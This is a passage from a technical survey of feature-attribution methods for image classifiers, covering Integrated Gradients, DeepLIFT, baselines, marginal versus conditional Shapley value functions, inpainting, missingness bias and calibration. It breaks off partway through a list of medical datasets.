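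To compute the integral, one adds up the gradients at evenly spaced values of α. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check, because a sum far from F(x) − F(x′) means the steps are too coarse. The number of steps doesn't grow with the number of pixels, so the method takes much less computation than sampling coalitions.

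### DeepLIFT's differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, avoids the integral. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, and records the difference Δ in every unit's activation. It then works backwards through the network, dividing each difference among the units that caused it, so that the contributions C of the input features satisfy

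$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta o = f(x) - f(x^0)$$

where x⁰ is the reference input. For a unit with one input x and one output y, such as a ReLU, the *Rescale rule* replaces the gradient with the ratio Δy/Δx. This ratio can be large even where the gradient is zero.

In the two-feature example, the network computes h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and outputs 1 − h. Moving from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. Multiplying this by the weights of −1 before and after the ReLU gives each feature an attribution of 1/2, the same as Integrated Gradients. Lundberg and Lee interpret the reference value as the feature's absent state, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values.

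The approximation can fail, for example when the output is the smaller of two inputs. The Rescale rule then gives all the credit to the smaller input, although raising the output above zero requires both. A second rule, RevealCancel, computes the effects of positive and negative changes separately, each with and without the other, and gives each input half the credit in this example.

DeepLIFT's scores can also depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that always give the same output:

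$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the gradients of the whole function.

Saturation affects some datasets more than others. Shrikumar and colleagues used each method's scores to choose up to 20% of the pixels to erase from images of handwritten digits, aiming to make a network mistake one digit for another. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel worked best. Integrated Gradients did about as well as the plain gradient multiplied by the pixel value, which suggests that saturation was uncommon on these images.

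### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated Gradients integrates over the region where the output rises, but also over the flat region after it. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) plotted the output of Inception-v3, a convolutional network, as a photograph of a harvester faded in from grey. The logit rose until α was about 0.33 and then stayed nearly constant.

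This plateau differs from the one in the removal experiments. At α = 0.33, every pixel is a third of the way from grey to its original value, so the early rise mainly shows that the network can recognise a low-contrast image. It gives little information about how many patches the network needs.

The output can stay flat while individual gradients are nonzero, as long as the terms in the chain-rule sum cancel. If one pixel's term is +5 and another's is −5, the output doesn't change, but both pixels accumulate large scores of opposite sign.

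Miglani and colleagues measured this effect by splitting the integral at the first value of α where the output had completed 90% of its rise. By completeness, the scores from the rising part sum to 90% of the total change, and those from the flat part sum to the remaining 10%. They compared the sizes of the two score vectors for 2,500 ImageNet images. They also tested how well each set of scores ranked the pixels by removing the highest-ranked pixels in one run and the lowest-ranked in another, then measuring the area between the two output curves, which is larger when the ranking is better.

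| Network | Average α at the split | Size of flat-part scores relative to rising-part scores | Area: rising part | Area: flat part | Area: whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

The flat part accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but its scores are about twice as large as those from the rising part, and its pixel rankings are much worse. Miglani and colleagues propose Split Integrated Gradients, which keeps only the rising part. Compared with using the whole path, this increased the area by 11 to 17% and made the scores 5 to 16% less sensitive to small random changes in the image. These gains are moderate, and other replacement values could give different results, since both the scores and the removal test used zero.

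Explaining probabilities instead of logits can reduce the noise. The softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by p(1 − p), where p is the class probability. This factor is about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the flat region of a confident prediction contributes almost no noise. If the output levels off at p = 0.6, the factor is 0.24 and much of the noise remains.

Other remedies change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) fades in the pixels with the smallest gradients first, instead of all pixels together. *IG2* (2024) uses gradients to construct both the path and the baseline, to try to leave the flat region sooner.

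### What a baseline assumes about absence

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects. But the formula multiplies each gradient by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a black pixel. A black dog's coat therefore scores zero, even if the network relies on it. Any other fixed baseline colour likewise gives a score of zero to pixels of that colour.

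Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. A baseline of 0 treats this extreme measurement as a missing one, so the reading receives no attribution for the prediction of high risk, even though it would be fatal.

They compared several alternatives on Inception-v4, a later version of the same network:

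- A blurred copy of the image removes detail without choosing a colour, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change and so tend to get low scores.
- A uniform random image has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will happen to match the real ones, and those pixels score close to zero.
- An average over many baselines reduces the effect of such accidental matches. *Expected gradients* uses randomly chosen training images as the baselines, with a random point on the path for each.

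Expected gradients still satisfies completeness once it converges, but it needs more samples than integrating from a single baseline does. It also requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones. Sturmfels and colleagues concluded that no baseline was clearly best, partly because removal tests also reflect how the network reacts to unfamiliar images.

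Scores from different baselines measure different things. In a linear model, a feature with weight 2 and value 5 scores 10 relative to a baseline of 0, but 0 relative to a baseline of 5. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise found that a feature with a large score under one baseline can be irrelevant under another. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows its baseline.

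### Between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Halfway along the path of Integrated Gradients, every pixel is at half strength, whereas halfway through a random order in the Shapley value, half of the pixels are at full strength and the rest are missing. The Shapley value is nevertheless Integrated Gradients applied to a different function, with each feature's probability of being visible in place of its brightness. This function, G(p₁, ..., pₙ), is the mean output when each feature i is independently visible with probability p_i. When all the probabilities equal p, the derivative of G with respect to p_i is the Banzhaf-style score β_i(p) from earlier, and averaging that score over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

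*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) connects the two methods in another way. Its method puts the features in a random order and gradually moves them from the baseline to their real values in groups of m. It scores each group with Integrated Gradients and averages the scores over all orders. If m equals the number of features, there is only one group, and the result is Integrated Gradients. If m = 1, the gradients for each feature add up to the change in output when that feature appears, so the result is Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value with hidden features held at the baseline.

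Fading features in together can divide credit differently from adding them one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Fading in both features together gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller throughout. Adding them one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each a score of 1/2. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

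Larger groups greatly reduce computation. Schut and colleagues treat each of a pixel's three color values as a feature, so a color image for ResNet-50 has 150,528 features. Evaluating one random order one feature at a time took about 12 minutes. With eight groups, MMBS, which estimates the scores from random orders and random points on each path, took 0.23 seconds per order.

On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they could compare the results with nearly converged Baseline Shapley values. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a map of zeros. With eight or more groups and 10,000 orders, the error was close to 0. With one group, which amounts to Integrated Gradients, it stayed above 1.1, so a map of zeros would have been closer to the Shapley values. The larger ImageNet models were too slow for a comparison with converged values.

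Schut and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They set features to zero (roughly the average colour) in order of their scores and averaged the class probability across the deletions, so a lower average is better. SmoothGrad, which appears in the table, averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MMBS, eight groups | 0.014 | 0.023 |
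| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Random order | 0.160 | 0.514 |

MMBS had the lowest average on both networks, though on the transformer its lead over Guided Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was negligible. MMBS also calculated 8,192 gradients per image, compared with 256 for plain Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad calculated 6,400 and still did worse, so computation probably explains only part of the difference.

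The baseline mattered here too. Schut and colleagues computed scores for ResNet-50 with five baselines (black, white, zero, noise and blur) and tested each set of scores with all five as replacements. MMBS always beat Integrated Gradients when the baseline and replacement matched, but in only 12 of the 20 combinations when they differed. With a black baseline and white replacements, for example, MMBS scored 0.183 and Integrated Gradients 0.080. The advantage of MMBS therefore depends partly on testing the scores with the same baseline used to compute them.

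### Tests with artificial evidence

Nobody knows which features of an ordinary photograph are redundant, so Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, constructed images whose redundant features were known. They placed two patches on a background of random noise and optimised the patches' pixels until a network trained on ImageNet responded in a chosen way.

In the saturation test, either patch alone produces the same output as both together, so a fair method should give them equal credit. Khakzar and colleagues measured the correlation between the two patches' scores across images, where higher is better. In the null-feature test, one patch activates the class being explained. The other activates a different class and has almost no effect on the explained one, whether or not the first patch is present. Here they measured the null patch's share of the total attribution,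 which should be close to zero.

| Method | Null patch's share | Correlation between redundant patches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.310 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.212 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.221 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | −0.680 |

Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, has the highest correlation. But it also assigns high importance to the null patch, so it probably highlights both redundant patches because it highlights almost everything. For this reason, Khakzar and colleagues warn against interpreting the saturation results without the null-feature results. Extremal perturbations assign almost no importance to the null patch, but they usually select only one of the redundant patches, because one is enough to preserve the prediction.

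The poor result for Integrated Gradients may reflect real effects that the test doesn't count. The method provably gives zero to any feature that never affects the output, but removing a whole null patch changed the output by about 7% on average. The optimisation also didn't control what happens when a patch is only partly faded, and Integrated Gradients uses those intermediate images. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT's backward pass with Shapley values, did even worse, and Khakzar and colleagues suspect that the backward pass is the cause.

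The correlation is also an imperfect measure of fairness. Suppose the output is the same for every image and the two patches share all the credit. Completeness then fixes the sum of their scores, so one score must fall when the other rises. Splits that vary between 45/55 and 55/45 would give a correlation of −1, although every split is nearly equal. Comparing the two scores within each image would test fairness more directly.

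## What is put in place of a removed feature

Removing a dog's ear from a photograph requires choosing what to put in its place. The replacement can be grey, a blur, a piece of another photograph or a newly generated ear. With a transformer, the ear can also be left out without a replacement. Each option defines a different value function v(S).

### Colour, blur and noise

The simplest replacement is a baseline image x′ chosen in advance. If x_S is the visible part of the image x, and x′_S̄ is the baseline's content at the hidden positions, then

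$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S) = f(x_S,\; x'_{\bar S})$$

Filling a removed region with a fixed colour works only if the classifier doesn't associate that colour with any class. Black is a poor choice for night scenes, and the mean colour of ImageNet photographs, a mid-grey, is a poor choice for elephants. Even a neutral colour can reveal the object's shape, because the edge of the filled region may trace its outline.

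In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in four ways. Inception-v3 classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly.

| Filling | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The generated background is a useful reference because it removes the bird but keeps the scene. The classifier presumably gets most of that 8.9% right from the scene alone. The figure for grey is higher, probably because the bird's silhouette is still visible.

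Blurring removes fine detail but preserves colour, position and rough shape, so it removes the evidence only if the evidence lies in fine detail. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire images, the average probability of the original class was still 0.32. If blur stands for absence, the output for a fully blurred image is treated as the output with nothing visible, and Shapley values divide among the patches only the difference between the original image's probability and the blurred image's.

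Noise gives the lowest accuracy, below that of the scene alone. This suggests that the noise itself pushes predictions towards other classes, so the low accuracy doesn't make noise the best way to remove a bird. Grey can also push predictions towards other classes. About a fifth of LIME's greyed-out samples had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) as the top prediction.

### Fillings from other photographs

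The filling can also come from the data. For each coalition, we draw another photograph X at random, copy its content into the hidden positions, run the model, and average over many draws:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\big]$$

This method draws the hidden patches from their *marginal* distribution, which ignores what the visible patches show. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats it as the baseline method with a random baseline, so its Shapley values are averages of those for individual baselines. Filling the hidden patches once with their mean gives the same result for a linear model, but not for an image classifier, because the output for an average photograph (a grey blur) differs from the average output for photographs.

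Ignoring the visible patches makes sense only if patches are unrelated. In a photograph they aren't, and the dog may end up with a piece of sofa in its chest. The *conditional* value function instead averages only over images that agree with x on the visible patches:

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

This is the same average, f̄(S), that gave the best possible guess in the removal experiments. It is hard to compute because no two photographs are likely to share even one patch exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if we look for exact matches anyway, the ear and the carpet get the same Shapley value, whatever the classifier does. Once the first patch is visible, the only match in the dataset is the original photograph, so the output jumps to its final value, and every patch is equally likely to come first in a random order.

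Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead use an inpainter, a network trained to fill holes in photographs with plausible content based on the visible part. Their method, FIDO, learns a probability for every pixel, starting from one half, to find a small region that preserves the prediction. This takes about a minute per image. They acknowledge that the results depend on how well the generative model captures the distribution of real images.

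This limit matters most when little of the image is visible. Agarwal and Nguyen gave the same inpainter photographs of birds with the background missing, and it pasted feathers and beaks into the background. It was trained to continue a scene into a hole, not to build a scene around an object. They therefore optimise masks by searching for a region to remove, so that the inpainter replaces the object with background. Chang and colleagues chose to search for regions to keep, because they found more artefacts when they searched for regions to remove. They suspect that searching for regions to remove is too easy, since raising the score of any of the 999 other classes is enough to lower that of the original class.

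Computing Shapley values requires both kinds of filling. About a quarter of the weight is on coalitions that keep fewer than 50 patches, which leaves an inpainter little of the image to work from.

### Leaving the patch out

A vision transformer doesn't need a replacement for removed patches. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues delete tokens after the model adds the position embeddings and before the first attention layer. This avoids using a replacement colour that could suggest an unrelated class, and each run is faster with fewer tokens. Their method, TIS, keeps 98 of the 196 tokens at a time and scores each patch by the mean output over the selections that include it.

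For the dog that covers 120 patches, keeping 98 tokens is too many. Even a selection with all 76 background patches contains 22 dog patches, and the simplified classifier needs only ten. The output is therefore 1 for every selection, and every patch gets the same score. Deleting tokens avoids having to choose a colour, but someone still has to choose the coalition size.

Coalitions of different sizes also leave different numbers of tokens, which makes them awkward to process together. Attention masking keeps all the tokens in the computation but blocks information from the hidden ones. In each attention layer, the model computes three vectors from every token j: a query q_j, a key k_j and a content vector u_j. (The usual name for the last one is "value", but it has nothing to do with v(S).) Let m_j be 1 for visible tokens and 0 for hidden ones, and let h be the length of the key vectors.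 The weight of token j in the new vector for token i is then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{h})}{\sum_l m_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{h})}$$

and the new vector is the sum of a_ij u_j over all j. Covert and colleagues write this for all tokens at once as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top - (1 - M)\cdot\infty}{\sqrt{h}}\right) U$$

where the rows of Q, K and U are the queries, keys and content vectors, and every row of M lists the values m_j. The infinity applies only to hidden tokens.

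A hidden token disappears from both the numerator and the denominator, so the new vector of a visible token depends only on visible tokens. The other steps in a layer, a normalisation and a small fully connected network, process each token separately, so they can't bring hidden content back in. After every layer, the visible tokens therefore still contain nothing from the hidden patches. This includes the extra token, which is always visible and produces the prediction after the last layer. The output is exactly the same as if the hidden tokens had been deleted. Models that average the final tokens instead of using the extra one have to leave the hidden tokens out of the average.

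The mask has to come before the softmax, because otherwise the hidden token still influences the output through the denominator. Suppose the exponentials in the formula are 2 and 1 for two visible tokens and 5 for a hidden one. Masking before the softmax gives the visible tokens weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Masking after it gives them 2/8 and 1/8, which would change to 2/4 and 1/4 if the hidden token had different content and its exponential were 1.

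When attention masking blocks the hidden patches, how sensible the model's output is depends on whether it was trained on partial images. An ideal surrogate trained with attention masking outputs the conditional average. Without such training, a masked model's output generally doesn't match any of the three value functions.

### A feature and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two binary features that shows how much the replacement matters. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows v(S) and the resulting scores when both features are 1.

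| | Baseline of 0 | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only x₁ visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ visible | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out scores of x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Marginal and conditional removal differ only when x₂ alone is visible. Marginal removal draws x₁ independently of x₂, so the output averages 1/2. Under conditional removal, x₁ must be 1 because x₂ is 1, so the output is 1. Whichever feature is revealed first under conditional removal therefore raises the output by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, which gives each a Shapley value of 1/4.

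With conditional removal, leave-one-out assigns zero to both features, as it does to the ear in the saturated dog example. But here the redundancy is in the data rather than the model, which uses only x₁, and conditional removal carries that redundancy into v(S).

More copies make the effect stronger. With m identical features, the conditional v(S) is 1 when any of them is visible, so each has a Shapley value of 1/(2m) and a Banzhaf value of 1/2^m. For m = 60, these are 1/120 and about 9 × 10^−19. Marginal removal still gives 1/2 to x₁ and zero to each copy.

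### The model's own function or realistic data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal one as an approximation, assuming the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right definition, and that attempts to approximate the conditional one more closely make SHAP worse.

Their argument is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the outside world. To measure the effect of some inputs, we should set them by hand and leave the others at their usual distribution. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, with Y for the output, this is

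$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\; X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Setting x₂ to 1 by hand doesn't change x₁, and the model never uses x₂, so the output stays the same and x₂ should score zero, even though we can infer x₁ from observing that x₂ is 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with real data. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from the records of 442 patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such scores could make a model appear to use a feature it doesn't. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a fixed baseline, which gives unused features a score of zero.

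Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional removal. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. A network can make the same predictions without using the sex feature when the other features together reveal a person's sex.

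Both scores for the second network can be correct. Changing only the entry for sex in a person's record apparently wouldn't change the output, which fits the marginal score of zero. But the predictions still differ between men and women about as much as before, which fits the conditional score. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination should therefore prefer the conditional score, although it can't show whether the model uses the entry for sex directly.

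The conditional score depends heavily on the data. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the class given the visible features. Frye and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They retrained the model on all 1,024 combinations of features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original model. Conditional scores are therefore useful for finding predictive features, but less useful for distinguishing two models that behave alike on the data.

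Frye and colleagues also show that marginal removal can misidentify the reason for a prediction. They generated examples with 20 features that all measured the same hidden value, either 0 or 1, with a little noise. In 1% of the examples, the first five features indicated the opposite value from the rest. An outlier detector identified these examples with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations failed far less often.

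The marginal explanations failed because they combined features from examples with different hidden values, which turned ordinary inputs into outliers. The test also favoured conditional removal because the exact distribution of the data was known. For photographs, that distribution has to be approximated.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, sides with marginal removal. For two correlated features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of two sets of causal scores, one assuming that X₁ causes X₂ and the other assuming the reverse. If the model is linear with weights β₁ and β₂, and the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the score of X₁ is

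$$\phi_1 = \Big(\beta_1 + \frac{\rho \beta_2}{2}\Big)\, x_1 \;-\; \frac{\rho \beta_1}{2}\, x_2$$

Even if β₁ is zero, X₁ gets a score of ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld concludes that using conditional removal means mistaking correlation for causation, while the unrealistic inputs created by marginal removal are a practical problem that can be partly fixed.

This is a good argument against interpreting conditional scores as causal effects. It is weaker if we interpret them as how much seeing the ear tells us about the classifier's prediction, because that is not a causal claim. The practical problem is also serious for image classifiers, which can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

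Other proposals change the value function. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how features cause one another and divides each feature's effect into a direct and an indirect part. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) includes the probability density p of the data, so the scores sum to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) instead of f(x) − f(x′). Neither is easy to apply to photographs, because image patches don't cause one another and the probability density of an image is hard to estimate.

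### Inpainting a large object

Realistic replacements can make a feature seem unimportant even when the model relies on it. Suppose a dog fills a photograph and we remove its ear. A good inpainter uses the rest of the dog to paint another ear, so the model's output barely changes and the ear scores close to zero.

This can happen even if the classifier has no redundancy. In the adding classifier from earlier, each of the 120 dog patches contributes 0.1 to the log-odds, so greying out 60 of them lowers the log-odds from 10 to 4. If an inpainter restores those 60 patches from the other half of the dog, the log-odds stay at 10, and the classifier appears saturated even though every patch contributes to its output.

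A surrogate can have the same effect without generating any pixels, because it may learn to recognise the dog from 10 patches even if the original model needs 60. The long plateau that Covert and colleagues measured on ImageNette could therefore be partly due to the surrogate.

The existing measurements support this argument only indirectly. Chang and colleagues masked random pixels in 1,000 images and found that the correct class had a higher probability when either of two generative networks filled the pixels than when they were filled with the mean colour, blur or noise. Agarwal and Nguyen give an example in which a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the probability of the freight car class from 0.832 to 0.391, whereas an inpainter filled in the missing part of the car. They report that the drops were often smaller with inpainting.

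Smaller drops could also mean that inpainting avoids the disruption that grey causes. When Agarwal and Nguyen placed a large square outside the object, grey changed the probability by 0.09 on average and inpainting by 0.04. Neither study compared patch scores for large and small objects, so the claim that realistic fillings increase saturation is still an inference.

Some parts of a large object can still score above zero with inpainting. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a white breed of dog, the inpainted samples often kept a high probability unless the dog's eye was missing. LIME's maps consistently highlighted the eye with these samples but looked random with grey ones. The inpainter had presumably restored plain fur better than the eye. A high score can therefore mean that a part is important to the classifier, that the inpainter can't reconstruct it, or both.

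Removing the whole object avoids the problem, because the inpainter then has only the background to continue. In the bird experiment, this left far less evidence than blurring did. Inpainting is therefore better suited to removing whole objects than to scoring their patches one at a time.

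## Missingness bias and how it is reduced

Blacking out part of a photograph can change a classifier's output because it removes evidence or because the black squares form a pattern of their own. Jain and colleagues tried to separate these causes on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed 16 by 16 patches, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and deleting their tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

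### Drift towards crossword puzzles

With a random half of the patches blacked out, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the 1,000 classes, much as they were for complete images.

The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues first removed the patches that a saliency map rated least relevant, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes. They then used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to check how closely the new predictions were related to the old ones. With a quarter of the image removed, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly irrelevant to the picture. The transformer's mistakes were more sensible, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

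Other fixed colours and random noise gave similar results for the ResNet. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Missingness bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the overlap was almost as low as between random explanations. For the transformer, the overlap was perfect only because its tokens were deleted rather than replaced with a colour, so this result doesn't show that its scores are right.

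In a second, more informative experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the top-scoring patches in each of four maps and recorded how soon the prediction changed. The maps were the network's own LIME map, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four worked about equally well. On the transformer, removing patches by its own map changed the prediction fastest, followed by the map from the transformer trained with a different seed, while the ResNet's map and the random one had little effect. Both LIME and this test black out patches for the ResNet, so the ResNet result could reflect a bad map, a bad test or both.

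Deleting tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. With blacked-out patches, ViT-S was already far less biased than the ResNet, and deleting the tokens reduced the bias further.

### Turning the drift into a number

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the drift with a KL divergence between class frequencies. Let q_y be the share of complete inputs for which y is the top class, and r_y the share after random removal. Then

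$$\text{bias} = \sum_y r_y \ln \frac{r_y}{q_y}$$

The bias is zero when the classifier predicts each class as often after removal as it does on complete images. Suppose it predicts four classes equally often on complete images. If removal raises the share of one class from 25% to 52% and the other three shrink equally, the bias is about 0.17.

Class frequencies can match even when individual predictions are wrong. If a classifier labels 100 scans "tumour" and 100 "healthy", and removing features flips every label, the frequencies are unchanged and the bias is zero.

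A model can also have a positive bias even when it handles missing patches perfectly. Suppose 70% of the complete scans are classified as healthy. With every patch hidden, the best possible output is a probability of 0.7 for "healthy" on every scan, so "healthy" is always the top class and the bias is ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. The measure is therefore most useful when enough of the image is visible to identify the class.

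### Training a surrogate

A direct remedy is to train on images with missing patches. The surrogate that Covert and colleagues used in their removal experiments is a copy g of the original classifier f, fine-tuned to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_S \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x) \,\|\, g(x_S)\big) \Big]$$

This is the average divergence from the removal experiments, which splits into information lost and handling error. Training can't change the information lost, and the handling error is zero only when the surrogate outputs the average of the original's predictions over all images with the same visible patches. The best output is therefore

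$$g^*(x_S) = \bar f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

If three equally likely images share the visible patches and the original model gives them "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ideal surrogate outputs the average, 0.6.

This result holds for every coalition that training can produce, provided the network is flexible enough and has enough data. Covert and colleagues drew the number of visible patches uniformly and then chose that many patches at random. Nearly empty images, which are needed to compute Shapley values, were therefore as common in training as nearly full ones.

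Training can also include only the removals that a given test uses. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), half of the training inputs are complete and half lack one of 16 large patches, because the benchmark never removes more than one. A model trained this way is not specifically prepared for inputs that lack 150 small patches.

### Which model does the surrogate explain?

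Jain and colleagues object that a retrained network is a different model, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original. The formula for the ideal surrogate makes this objection more precise, because the only information it uses about the original is its predictions for complete images. The surrogate therefore has the same weakness as conditional removal, which is that two classifiers that agree on every real photograph get the same scores, even if one uses the dog's ear and the other its tail.

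One way to avoid the objection is to train the original classifier on partial images from the start. If the targets are the true labels, its ideal output is the probability of each class given the visible patches. The model being explained is then also the one in use, but this does not help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, prefer this approach for text. They first reject the common argument that one can't tell whether a model's confidence fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. They reply that the cause is clear for a single trained model, since removing words changed its output, and that a model for which such inputs were familiar would be a different model.

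Hase and colleagues are concerned that people expect an explanation to show what the model has learned from data. Suppose someone trains a classifier to judge the sentiment of single words and then replaces each word with a mask token that never appeared in training. The data doesn't determine the output for that token, so the output depends on the random starting weights and other training choices, as does every score computed from it. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned".

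Counterfactual Training adds to every training batch a copy of each text with only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens left and the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. When random tokens were removed, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with standard training.

The same study also compared ways of removing tokens. When the model had not been trained to handle removed tokens, attention masking and the mask token worked best, and averaging over plausible replacement words was often more than ten points worse. After that training, the differences between the retested methods almost disappeared.

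### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and correct only its output. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z that the classifier produces for a partial input and applies an affine map:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Here W is a square matrix with one row per class, and b is a vector of shifts. For example, if black patches always raise the "healthy" logit by 2, b can subtract 2. W can also correct errors that depend on the other logits.

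The training target is the class that the unmodified classifier predicts for the complete input. If that class is y, the loss for one partial input is

$$-R(z)_y + \ln \sum_k e^{R(z)_k}$$

The first term is linear in W and b, and the second is a convex function of quantities that are linear in W and b, so the whole loss is convex. Any local minimum is therefore also a global minimum, which guarantees the best affine correction for the training data. That correction may still not be good enough. If two scans have the same logits after removal, no choice of W and b can restore the difference between them.

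The size of the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate map, or calibrator, for each removal rate. For images they use 16 rates, from 0 to 15/16. Fitting one calibrator took at most five seconds in their timing runs.

They tested MCal on eight medical datasets:

- brain MRI scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and breast tissue images (BreakHis), with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer;
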